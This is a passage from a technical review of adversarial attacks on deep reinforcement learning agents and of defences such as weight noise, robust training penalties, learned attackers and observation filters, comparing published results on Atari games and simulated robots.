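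There is still a reasonable argument that noise in the weights can protect a network, even when the attacker knows everything except the current draw. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally random. A network with fixed weights is predictable, so an attacker can tailor a perturbation to it. But randomness helps only if different draws of the weights are vulnerable to different perturbations, because an attacker with one perturbation that works against nearly all of the draws doesn't need to know which is in use.

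### Three Atari games with noisy weights

The 2018 study used Enduro, Assault and a game it calls "Blackout", presumably a misprint for Breakout. For each game, Behzadan and Munir trained two ordinary DQNs with ε-greedy exploration and two NoisyNet versions. After 200 million training iterations, they attacked the agents using FGSM with a budget of 1/255, both with full access to the target and through a replica of it.

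The attacks did less harm to NoisyNet than to the ordinary DQN in all three games. Behzadan and Munir found a significant improvement under the black-box attack, and they offer the "preliminary interpretation" that random weights make perturbations transfer less well from the replica.

They also repeated their earlier black-box attack on agents that were still learning. The ordinary DQN's performance kept getting worse in every game. NoisyNet's performance also got worse, but much less so, and in Assault the attack had almost no effect on it.

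The paper presents these results only as plots. Behzadan and Munir claim only that weight noise mitigates the attacks, and they call the results "a promising starting point" for further work. In their survey two years later, Ilahi and colleagues describe the technique as "very effective" against attacks at training and test time, in both white-box and black-box settings. The experiments covered two networks per method, three games and a single one-step attack, which is too little evidence for that claim.

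The white-box result would be the more informative one if the set-up were clearer. If the attacker computed the gradient from the same weights that chose the agent's next action, the noise would cause no mismatch, and any remaining advantage for NoisyNet would suggest a better policy. However, Behzadan and Munir do not state whether the agents kept redrawing their weights at test time, or which draw the attacker used. If the attacker used one draw and the agent acted on another, the "white-box" attack was a transfer attack between two versions of the same network.

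### An earlier study with the opposite result

A few months earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had compared the same two exploration methods on Breakout and Pong in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. The attacker had full access to the weights and used FGSM with a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255. The paper was mainly about learning under attack. Once an agent had nearly finished learning, the attacker began to perturb each of its training observations with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.

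The agents' returns fell and then recovered at perturbation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, but did not recover within the experiment at 0.8 and 1. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, later derived a threshold of one half, assuming that every perturbation succeeds and that the agent samples its past experience uniformly. Below that threshold, unperturbed experiences outnumber perturbed ones in the agent's memory.

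During training, the ε-greedy agents lost less return before they began to recover, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover in fewer iterations. Behzadan and Munir then froze the policies and perturbed every observation. In all cases, the ε-greedy agents got higher returns than the NoisyNet agents, the reverse of what the 2018 study found.

| | 2017 study | 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout, Pong | Enduro, Assault, "Blackout" |
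| FGSM budget | 0.004 | 1/255 (about 0.0039) |
| Test-time attacks | White-box | White-box and black-box |
| Main training conditions before the test | Some or all observations perturbed | No attack |
| Better under test-time attack | ε-greedy | NoisyNet |

The 2018 paper cites the earlier one as work on countermeasures but does not discuss the conflict between them. The software is an unlikely cause, because both studies used the same published code. The choice of games may partly explain the conflict, but if "Blackout" is Breakout, the studies conflict even on a game they share.

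Behzadan and Munir hypothesise that the 2017 result arose because the ε-greedy agents took longer to start recovering, so they saw more perturbed frames and learned to cope with a wider variety of them. They note that this needs further testing. If it is right, the result is weak evidence about agents trained without an attack, which would remove most of the conflict. But the 2017 comparison appears to include such agents, and the ε-greedy ones did better there as well.

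Another possibility is that the noise had mostly disappeared by the time of the test. Fortunato and colleagues saw it shrink in both noisy layers in Pong, so a Pong agent may have ended up close to an ordinary network with fixed weights. This would explain why mismatch gave no benefit in Pong, but not why NoisyNet did worse than ε-greedy.

The studies may also have compared different quantities. The 2017 paper compares the returns the agents earned under attack, while the 2018 paper emphasises how severely the attack affected each agent. These measures can rank agents differently, because an agent that starts from a higher score can lose more under attack and still earn a higher return.

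Finally, the difference could be due to chance. Two agents trained the same way from different random weights can differ considerably in how well they withstand an attack. The 2018 study used two networks per method and game, and the 2017 paper does not give a number. With so few networks, an effect of the exploration method is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. Chance seems at least as likely as any of the other explanations.

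### Retraining on randomly disturbed frames

Noise can also go into the observations during training. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) started with an A3C agent that had already learned to play Pong. They added either uniform random noise or FGSM perturbations to every frame and kept training the agent until it played well again. They then froze the policy and attacked it with FGSM at budgets of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

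Retraining with enough random noise made the agent more resistant to FGSM, and retraining with FGSM perturbations may have worked even better. The agents retrained on FGSM also resisted perturbations much larger or smaller than those they had trained on. This gives some support to the idea that random disturbance during training can produce a better policy, since a frozen policy no longer benefits from the noise of its training. The support for NoisyNet is indirect, however, because noise in the pixels and noise in the weights affect a network differently.

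Kos and Song call the results preliminary and warn that slower attacks based on optimisation might still succeed. They also mapped the action the network chose across a two-dimensional slice of the input space, with the FGSM direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. Before retraining, the slice was already divided into many regions with different actions. After retraining with either kind of perturbation, it looked even more fragmented. One would expect the opposite if retraining had simply moved the harmful regions farther away, although one slice around one frame is weak evidence.

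They also found that an attacker who recomputed the perturbation only every tenth frame, and reused it on the nine frames in between, did as much damage as one who recomputed it every frame. Perturbing only every tenth frame and leaving the others clean was not very effective. So a perturbation can keep working as the observation changes. A defence that redraws the weights needs perturbations to stop working when the weights change. That is a separate question, but an attacker can approach it in a similar way.

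### How much one draw reveals

The linear model from the earlier sections shows how much protection random weights could give. Suppose the mean weights are all +m or −m, the attacker may change each input by one grey level, and each weight has independent Gaussian noise with σ = m. The noise is then as large as the mean weights, as it is on average when NoisyNet begins training. An attacker who knows the mean weights can still shift the mean score by 111m.

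Now suppose that the attacker has only one draw of the weights and moves each input according to the sign of the drawn weight. The drawn weight has the same sign as its mean unless the noise pushes it past zero, which requires a deviation of more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. The signs therefore agree with probability Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With this share of matching signs, the earlier formula for transfer gives a shift in the mean score of

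111m × (2 × 0.841 − 1) ≈ 0.68 × 111m ≈ 76m.

Even with this much noise, an attack built on a single draw achieves about 68 per cent of the full effect. With σ at half the size of the weights, it achieves 95 per cent. (The product noise in the DQN version of NoisyNet has smaller typical values than Gaussian noise, and with σ = m the corresponding figure is about 79 per cent.)

The attacker can recover the rest of the shift by averaging several draws of the weights. The average of K independent draws has noise of σ/√K, so for σ = m the signs agree with probability Φ(√K). Averaging four draws gives 95 per cent of the full shift, and averaging ten gives 99.8 per cent. An attacker who knows μ doesn't need to sample, because in a linear model the gradient of the mean score is μ.

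The noise disrupts the policy itself much more. Under the earlier assumption about pixel values, the typical score without noise is about 84m, and the noise in the weights adds a random error with a standard deviation of 84m. Noise this large would often change the action even without an attacker. The policy can reduce the problem by learning a smaller σ, but then an attacker can estimate the mean weights more accurately from a single draw.

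In the linear model, an averaged attack's effect on the mean score can be reduced only by making the mean weights smaller relative to the scores that separate the actions. Random variation around the mean weights does not help. The exact percentages don't carry over to real networks, which are non-linear and whose draws might have weak directions that partly cancel in the average. Experiments would have to measure whether the draws of a trained NoisyNet share their weak directions.

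### Defences that only hide the gradient

The same averaging works on non-linear networks. The attacker wants to raise the expected loss over the noise, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[J(w(z), x)] = E[∇ₓ J(w(z), x)] ≈ (1/K) · Σ_k ∇ₓ J(w(z_k), x).

The attacker draws K sets of weights, computes a gradient for each, and takes a step using the average. A PGD attack repeats this process for each step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this idea, called *expectation over transformation*, against randomised image classifiers. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the network and how the defence generates its randomness, but not the random values themselves. For NoisyNet, the attacker would know μ and σ but not the current z.

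Their broader concern was *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Randomness can cause this, as can operations with no usable derivative and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, whose robustness to white-box attacks was claimed but not proven. Seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

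One of the six was Dhillon and colleagues' *stochastic activation pruning* (SAP). It randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals, keeping large ones more often, and scales up those that remain to compensate. It does not change the weights. Dhillon and colleagues had already tried averaging in their own tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked the defended network in four small steps, averaging ten random draws at each. With an attack budget of four grey levels, the network still classified 76.7 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 31.0 per cent for the undefended one.

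Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws at each step, and they cut the accuracy to 9 per cent at almost the same budget and to zero at twice that budget. Their attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps, and they had fixed a numerical fault in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. An evaluation that averages over the noise can therefore still badly overestimate a defence if the rest of the attack is weak.

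In the original results, perturbations computed on the undefended network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 50.8 per cent, much further than perturbations computed on the defended network itself. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transferred one, so Athalye and colleagues treat this pattern as a symptom of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attribute it to the noise and heavy computation involved in attacking a random network with repeated steps. Other symptoms of gradient masking are that one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, raising the limit on the perturbation does not help the attacker, and an attack fails even with no limit.

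Most of these checks need attacks that Behzadan and Munir did not run in 2018, when they used one-step FGSM at a single budget. In *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, a review of the field from the same year, they noted that gradient masking and training on adversarial examples had both proved weak against adaptive adversaries, who design their attacks with knowledge of the defence.

### The nearest tests of noisy weights

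Dhillon and colleagues also tried weight noise, though on images. They added Gaussian noise at several levels to each weight of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. This did not significantly improve robustness to FGSM with averaged gradients, and more noise lowered accuracy under attack. Multiplying the weights by random factors did not help either.

Because the noise was added after training, this experiment separates the effect of mismatch from any benefit that noise might have during learning. Random weights alone offered no visible protection against an attacker who averages, which agrees with the linear calculation. The experiment doesn't test whether learning with noise produces a better policy. It also used an image classifier, which has no episode over which small errors can build up.

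SAP, by contrast, does have results in reinforcement learning. Dhillon and colleagues applied it to agents trained with an improved version of DQN on six Atari games. Without an attack, it lowered the reward in every game, by 4.5 to 65.8 per cent. Under FGSM at one grey level, the defended agents earned more than the undefended ones in five games, with gains ranging from 10.4 per cent in Assault to 3,425.9 per cent in Bowling. In the sixth, BattleZone, the defended agent earned 22 per cent less. The gains are relative to what the undefended agent earned under attack, so a very large percentage can mean that the undefended agent earned almost nothing. Athalye and colleagues broke SAP on images with a stronger attack but did not attack the Atari agents, so these gains may not survive that attack.

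There is less evidence for NoisyNet itself. A limited search of the literature up to 2026 found no independent replication of the 2018 result, and no test in which an attacker averaged gradients over the weight noise of a reinforcement learning policy. Two later studies come close. Behzadan and Hsu list weight noise among the methods they compare with a new exploration rule on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, but the robustness comparisons they describe are with ε-greedy. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) includes NoisyNet among the nine algorithms it evaluates with robustness certificates, but it obtains those certificates by adding noise to the observations rather than the weights.

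It is not known whether a policy trained with weight noise keeps more of its return than an ε-greedy policy when the attacker takes the noise into account. A test would need several games, enough training runs to measure how much results vary between them, and multi-step attacks that use gradients averaged over draws of the noise. Each policy would have to play both with its noise on and with z set to zero. If the advantage remained with the noise off, that would suggest training had produced a better policy. If it appeared only with the noise on, and shrank as the attacker averaged more draws, that would mean the noise had mainly made the attacker's gradients less accurate.

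## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

A defender can train the policy on attacked observations instead of adding noise to its weights. Kos and Song did this in Pong, as did Behzadan and Munir in their 2017 experiments. Both studies borrowed the method from image classification and left the learning algorithm unchanged.

Adding attacked observations to the training data had limited success. Zhang and colleagues report that Behzadan and Munir raised the score under attack in Pong from −21 to −5, still far from a perfect score. In most of the environments that Zhang and colleagues tried, the method either made training unstable or did little against strong attacks.

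Attacking a training picture leaves its label intact, but attacking an agent changes what the agent experiences next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge to reach its goal. If the attack destroys the observation whenever the agent is on the bridge, the agent can hardly ever cross, however long it trains, and it gets no reward to learn from. If the attack is too weak, the agent does not learn to resist attacks.

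### A penalty on observations that change the action

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent play on clean observations and adding a penalty to the training loss. For each state s in a training batch, the algorithm looks for the observation in the allowed set B(s) that does most to change the agent's action. In SA-DQN, their version for deep Q-networks (some papers write SA-DDQN), the penalty is

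R(θ) = Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} [ max_{a ≠ a*} Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c },

where a* is the action that the network prefers at the true observation s, and c is a small positive constant. The square bracket compares a* with its best rival at the perturbed observation ŝ. If the bracket is positive for any ŝ in B(s), that observation makes another action look better, and an attacker can use it. If the bracket is negative throughout B(s), a* always stays on top. The penalty still pushes until a* leads by at least c everywhere in B(s), and then stops having any effect. Training minimises the usual DQN loss plus κ times the penalty, and κ sets how much robustness counts.

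B(s) is too large to search fully when the input has 28,224 values, so the algorithm has to approximate the worst ŝ. If it searches with PGD, it may miss the worst ŝ, which makes the penalty too small. It can instead compute bounds on the Q-values that hold throughout B(s), but these can only overstate the danger, which makes the penalty too large. Zhang and colleagues used the PGD version to train the Pong DQN that scored 21 under PGD but had no certified decisions.

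A PPO policy outputs probabilities, so its penalty measures how far they can move. The justification is a bound on the harm that the best possible attacker can do:

max_s [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ), with α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max.

V(s) is the expected return from state s without an attacker, and Ṽ(s) is the expected return with one. R_max is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of actions.

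With a typical discount factor of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 R_max. Discounted returns can differ by at most 200 R_max, so the bound is informative only if D_TV stays below about 1 per cent in every state. The bound is a reason to keep D_TV small, but it gives a useful guarantee only for a policy whose action probabilities barely change under perturbation.

In practice, SA-PPO penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which bounds D_TV from above and is easier to compute. Robot policies usually draw each action from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance Σ, and for these the penalty becomes

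½ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ),

or half the squared shift in the mean action, measured relative to the policy's own randomness. This expression is smallest at ŝ = s, where its gradient is zero, so a search that starts from the true observation goes nowhere without a random push. The original code supplies the push with a noisy form of gradient ascent. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that this part of the code contains an error, which later methods inherited by building on it.

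### RADIAL and interval bounds

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies entirely on bounds that hold throughout B(s). *Interval bound propagation* is the simplest way to compute them. If a layer computes w·x + b and the attacker can change each input by up to ε, the output stays within ε · Σ|w_i| of its unperturbed value.

Take a network with one layer, two inputs and two actions:

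Q(x, up) = 3x₁ − x₂
Q(x, down) = 2x₁ − x₂

At x = (0.6, 0.4), "up" has a Q-value of 1.4 and "down" has 0.8. If ε is 0.1, the value of "up" can change by up to 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4 and the value of "down" by up to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The intervals are [1.0, 1.8] for "up" and [0.5, 1.1] for "down". They overlap between 1.0 and 1.1, so the intervals alone don't rule out an attack that makes "down" the preferred action.

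No attacker can actually make "down" score higher than "up". "Down" reaches 1.1 only when x₁ rises and x₂ falls, while "up" drops to 1.0 only when x₁ falls and x₂ rises, so the two can't happen together. Subtracting the formulas before bounding them gives Q(x, down) − Q(x, up) = −x₁, which stays between −0.7 and −0.5. The exact value of SA-DQN's square bracket here is therefore −0.5, meaning "up" always scores at least 0.5 higher than "down".

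In a deeper network, the algorithm passes both ends of each interval through the activation function and on to the next layer. It computes each layer's bounds as if all the inputs could take their worst values at once, so the error tends to grow with depth. Training on the bounds counteracts this because it favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

RADIAL's DQN version penalises overlap between the preferred action's interval and the others. Its PPO version changes the usual loss. Ordinary PPO uses the ratio r_t between the probability that the new policy gives to the action a_t and the probability that the old policy gave it. It also uses the advantage A_t, which estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. RADIAL replaces r_t with a worst-case ratio:

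L = E[ −min( r_t^wc · A_t, clip(r_t^wc, 1 − ε_c, 1 + ε_c) · A_t ) ]
r_t^wc = π^wc(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Here ε_c is PPO's usual limit on the size of an update, not the attack budget. π^wc is the lowest probability that any mean within the interval would give to a_t if the action is good (A_t > 0), and the highest if it is bad.

For example, suppose a policy's mean action is 1.4 without perturbation and ranges from 1.0 to 1.8 with it, and the standard deviation is 0.5. The agent tried the action 1.5, and it turned out well. The mean farthest from 1.5 is 1.0, which gives that action only 62 per cent of its unperturbed probability density. RADIAL computes the loss from this lower density, so the policy can reduce the loss by narrowing the range as well as by making good actions more likely.

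### Attackers that learn

Both SA-DQN and RADIAL treat each decision separately, as FGSM and PGD do. The most harmful attacker may do less damage now to do more later. Suppose that one perturbation makes a walking robot waste a step and lose 1 point, while another tilts it slightly with no immediate loss. Once the robot is tilted, a second small perturbation makes it fall and lose 100 points. An attacker that plans ahead chooses the tilt, while an attack that searches for the largest immediate change in the action may choose the wasted step.

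Planning ahead to maximise a total is what reinforcement learning does. If the policy π stays fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state s, its "action" is the observation ŝ that it shows the policy, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's return under the best attack satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ].

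Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to Ṽ, but this requires solving the minimum exactly in every state, which is possible only in small problems. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains a neural network as the attacker, a method now known as SA-RL.

An SA-RL attacker has to output a perturbation for every input value, which means 28,224 numbers for an Atari frame stack. PA-AD, from Sun and colleagues (2022), makes the task easier by splitting it in two. A learned "director" picks a target action, and an FGSM step then looks for a perturbation that makes the policy take it. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions. A third method, robust Sarsa (RS), learns a value function for the fixed policy and uses its gradient to choose perturbations.

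*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference this makes with scores for a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2d. Each score is the median of 17 agents trained with the same method. The attacker could change each input by 0.05. MAD is a gradient attack that searches for the largest change in the policy's action probabilities.

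| Training method | No attack | MAD (gradient) | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |

SA-PPO loses less than 1 per cent of its return under the gradient attack, MAD, but 80 per cent under PA-AD. The undefended PPO policy also loses only 3 per cent under MAD, so anyone who tested with MAD alone would conclude that this walker hardly needs a defence.

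A learned attacker's training can fail, and PA-AD still depends on a gradient step to carry out the director's choice. The agent's return under a learned attacker is therefore only an upper bound on its return under the strongest possible attacker.

### Putting long-term harm into the training

The 2021 paper also used its attacker for training, in a method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA freezes the agent and trains the attacker against it, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent on attacked episodes, and repeats. The PA-ATLA variant uses a PA-AD attacker instead. In Andam and colleagues' tests on the HalfCheetah robot, ATLA took about twice as long to train as plain PPO, and PA-ATLA almost four times as long.

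WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates long-term harm without training an attacker. It uses bounds on the policy's output to work out the set A_adv(s) of actions that an attacker could cause in state s. It then trains a second value network towards the target

y = r + γ min_{a ∈ A_adv(s′)} Q_worst(s′, a),

which assumes that the attacker will cause the worst of these actions at every later step. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high Q_worst. WocaR-RL also includes an SA-PPO-style penalty, with more weight on states where a wrong action would be disastrous. According to Andam and colleagues, however, the published code leaves out these weights, so earlier results for WocaR-RL may describe a simpler method than the one in the paper.

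CAR-DQN, which Li and several of the same colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the DQN's basic training loss. Ordinary DQN training reduces the average Bellman error, and a low average can hide a few observations with large errors, which are the ones an attacker would use. For each remembered transition, CAR-DQN takes the largest error over the allowed observations,

max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} | r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |,

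and gives the transitions with the largest errors more weight in the batch. The target uses the clean next state, so in contrast to WocaR-RL, the network still learns the values of ordinary, unattacked play. It just has to give the same values for every observation in B(s).

Andam and colleagues' own method, *Advis*, reuses the worst-case probabilities from RADIAL to estimate a whole episode's return. It takes episodes that the agent has already played and reweights each one by how likely the policy would have been to act in the same way under attack:

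Ĵ_worst = (1/N) Σ_i ρ_i G_i, with ρ_i = Π_t π^wc(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t),

where G_i is the return of episode i. Because the ratios multiply, small effects at single steps add up over the episode. If an attack makes each action 10 per cent less likely, for instance, ten steps have a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Over a thousand steps the weight would be practically zero and the estimate useless, so Advis works with short stretches of play and starts training with a small attack budget. It needs no attacker and no additional network. With batches of similar size to the other methods, it took 1.4 times as long to train as plain PPO.

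### How much return the best policies keep

The success of a learned attack can depend on the attacker's own settings, such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defended policies. The strongest 5 per cent of combinations for one policy overlapped little with those for the others. Settings that worked well against one defence may therefore fail against another and make it look robust.

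For their main results, they ran 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds against each agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. This took about 8,300 processor-hours for each robot. Using several kinds of attacker also mattered, because PA-ATLA's lowest return on Walker2d was 3,737 under PA-AD and 4,701 under SA-RL, but 1,624 under robust Sarsa.

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots tested. How much it loses under attack depends on the reference return, so the table compares its return under the strongest attack with both its own unattacked return and the best unattacked return of any method in the same experiment.

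| Robot | Budget | Advis, no attack | Advis, strongest attack | Loss from own return | Loss from best unattacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,781 | 4,111 | 14% | 27% |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 40% | 56% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,627 | 2,155 | 53% | 66% |

On two of the three robots, the most robust policy thus earns less than half of what the best unattacked policy earns. The Walker2d result is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1,463. On Walker2d, SA-PPO does better than Advis when the score is averaged over somewhat more than the worst 2 per cent of attackers.

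Li and colleagues tested some of the same methods on the same robots with the same budgets and got very different results. These are the returns on HalfCheetah, where BAR-PPO is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Training method | Li and colleagues: no attack | Strongest attack | Andam and colleagues: no attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,780 | 1,443 | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 4,739 | 1,327 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
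| WocaR-RL | 4,723 | 2,270 | 5,666 | −89 |
| BAR-PPO | 4,837 | 3,181 | – | – |
| Advis | – | – | 4,781 | 4,111 |

Of the three methods that both studies tested, WocaR-RL is the best in one study and by far the worst in the other. Andam and colleagues ran every method without the SA-PPO penalty that earlier implementations had added to WocaR-RL, which probably explains its poor result in their study. If so, the penalty accounts for much of WocaR-RL's robustness in other studies.

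RADIAL's difference is harder to explain, because it did better against the larger set of attackers. The reason may be how each study chose its agents. Li and colleagues report the median of 17 agents. Andam and colleagues trained three agents per configuration and chose each method's training settings by how well the agents did against the same full set of attackers used for the final scores. Andam and colleagues' figures therefore show what a method can achieve after careful tuning, and a typical training run may do worse. Neither study tests the other's new method, so there is no fair comparison between BAR-PPO and Advis.

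### The cost when nobody attacks

Robust training can also lower the return on clean observations. Li and colleagues measured this drop by comparing ordinary PPO with *adversarially robust policy optimization* (ARPO), which maximises the return under the strongest attacker it can find and gives no separate weight to clean performance. Each cell shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six attacks.

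| Robot | PPO | ARPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO's clean return is 32 to 72 per cent lower than PPO's. On Ant, a four-legged robot, attacks barely reduce ARPO's return, but only because its clean return is already so low.

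Li and colleagues argue that good performance and robustness need not conflict. Earlier work had proved that when no allowed perturbation changes the optimal action, the optimal policy is also the most robust. They attribute the apparent conflict to the training process. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. Because the strongest attacker drives the scores of fragile policies very low, training may stop at a mediocre robust policy whose neighbors are all worse, even if a much better robust policy exists farther away. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

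The remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker attacker in training. This attacker looks for the observation that most changes the action probabilities, measured by KL divergence, instead of trying to minimise the agent's return. This change alone raised the clean return by 75 to 156 per cent compared with ARPO. It also raised the worst-case return on all four robots, though by only 4 per cent on Hopper. BAR-PPO, the full method, adds the ordinary PPO objective as well. Its clean return is higher than PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d and at most 7 per cent lower on the other two.

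BARPO trains policies against an attacker with the same objective as MAD, the gradient attack that barely slowed the undefended walker. So an attack that is too weak to test a policy can evidently still be useful for training one.

BAR-PPO's results show that most of ARPO's loss of clean return was avoidable, but ARPO is an extreme case, and some older methods had already avoided most of that loss. In the same experiments, SA-PPO's clean return was higher than PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, 5 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and practically equal on Ant. RADIAL was less consistent, and its clean return on Walker2d was 46 per cent lower than PPO's. BAR-PPO's main advantage over SA-PPO is a higher return under attack, although attacks still reduce its return by between 34 and 64 per cent.

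Schott and colleagues also weaken the training attacker, but by a different amount in each state. Their *reward-preserving* attack must leave the agent a way to earn a fraction α of the difference between the best return under the worst attack and the best return without one:

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ].

If the agent could earn 1,000 points without an attack and 200 under the worst one, an α of 0.6 means the agent must still be able to earn at least 680 under the attack. This condition allows only a weak attack on the narrow bridge but a much stronger one in open ground. Since nobody can compute these values exactly for a large problem, the method trains networks to estimate them. It then tries 40 attack strengths, finds the largest that meets the condition, and draws the actual strength at random, nearly always below that limit.

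Schott and colleagues took a trained HalfCheetah agent and trained it for another 30 million steps under such attacks. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well near that strength and worse at other strengths. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns across the range of strengths and also the best clean performance. The paper shows these returns only as curves, for one robot and three training runs per setting. The test attacks were one-step gradient attacks and random perturbations, so it is unknown how the agents would do against a learned attacker.

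### Benchmarks without robust training

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well filtering observations protects an ordinary policy without retraining it. In RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues tested six such filters on DQN, PPO and SAC agents (SAC is another algorithm that learns both a policy and a value function). Their score is the average return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack or a filter.

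The most vulnerable agent was a SAC policy for landing a simulated spacecraft, which scored 0.59 under PGD. Averaging the last three observations raised the score to 0.75, the best result for that attack, but a quarter of the return was still missing. In a driving task, where PGD had no effect on the SAC agent, the averaging by itself lowered the agent's score from 1.00 to 0.53. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones did even worse, scoring 0.17 in the driving task and below zero in the landing task.

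The attacks in these tests use the policy's gradients but ignore the filter. *ARB4WM* also tested attackers who account for it, using Dreamer agents, which choose actions from a memory they update with each new camera image. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them, but much less when the attacker included them in the gradient calculation. Filtering also helped more in a plate-sliding task, where the objects are large, than in a pole-balancing task, where blurring the image hides the thin pole.

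Without any filter, R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, succeeded in 98 per cent of trials on a set of robot-arm tasks when not attacked. Its average success rate across the attack budgets and the five kinds of optimised attack was 56 per cent. On a second set of tasks, which include walking and balancing, its score fell from 93 to 38 per cent of the maximum. Random noise with the same budgets reduced its success rate on the robot-arm tasks only to 87 per cent, and its score on the second set to 82 per cent.

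The timing of an attack matters because the agents have memory. On four of the tasks, R2-Dreamer kept about 71 per cent of the maximum score when the attack covered only the first half of each episode and 78 per cent when it covered only the second half. An early attack has more time to do damage, and it can leave errors in the agent's memory after it stops. Attacking only every fourth frame left 93 per cent of the maximum score, which suggests that clean images correct these errors fairly quickly.

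## Weak directions shared across states, games and training methods

Policies with noisy weights, robustly trained policies and policies behind filters can all still be attacked, possibly because part of the weakness comes from the environment. If a game's frames contain patterns that help a network choose actions but are easy to alter, any network trained only to maximize return will tend to rely on them, whatever its architecture or exploration method.

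### Features that predict well but break easily

The idea comes from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

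E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may add to each image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A *non-robust feature* in their sense helps a classifier predict the right label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. Suppose that most cat pictures in a collection contain a texture too faint to see, and few dog pictures do. A classifier trained on the collection tends to use the texture because it helps distinguish cats from dogs, but an attacker can add or erase it without anyone noticing.

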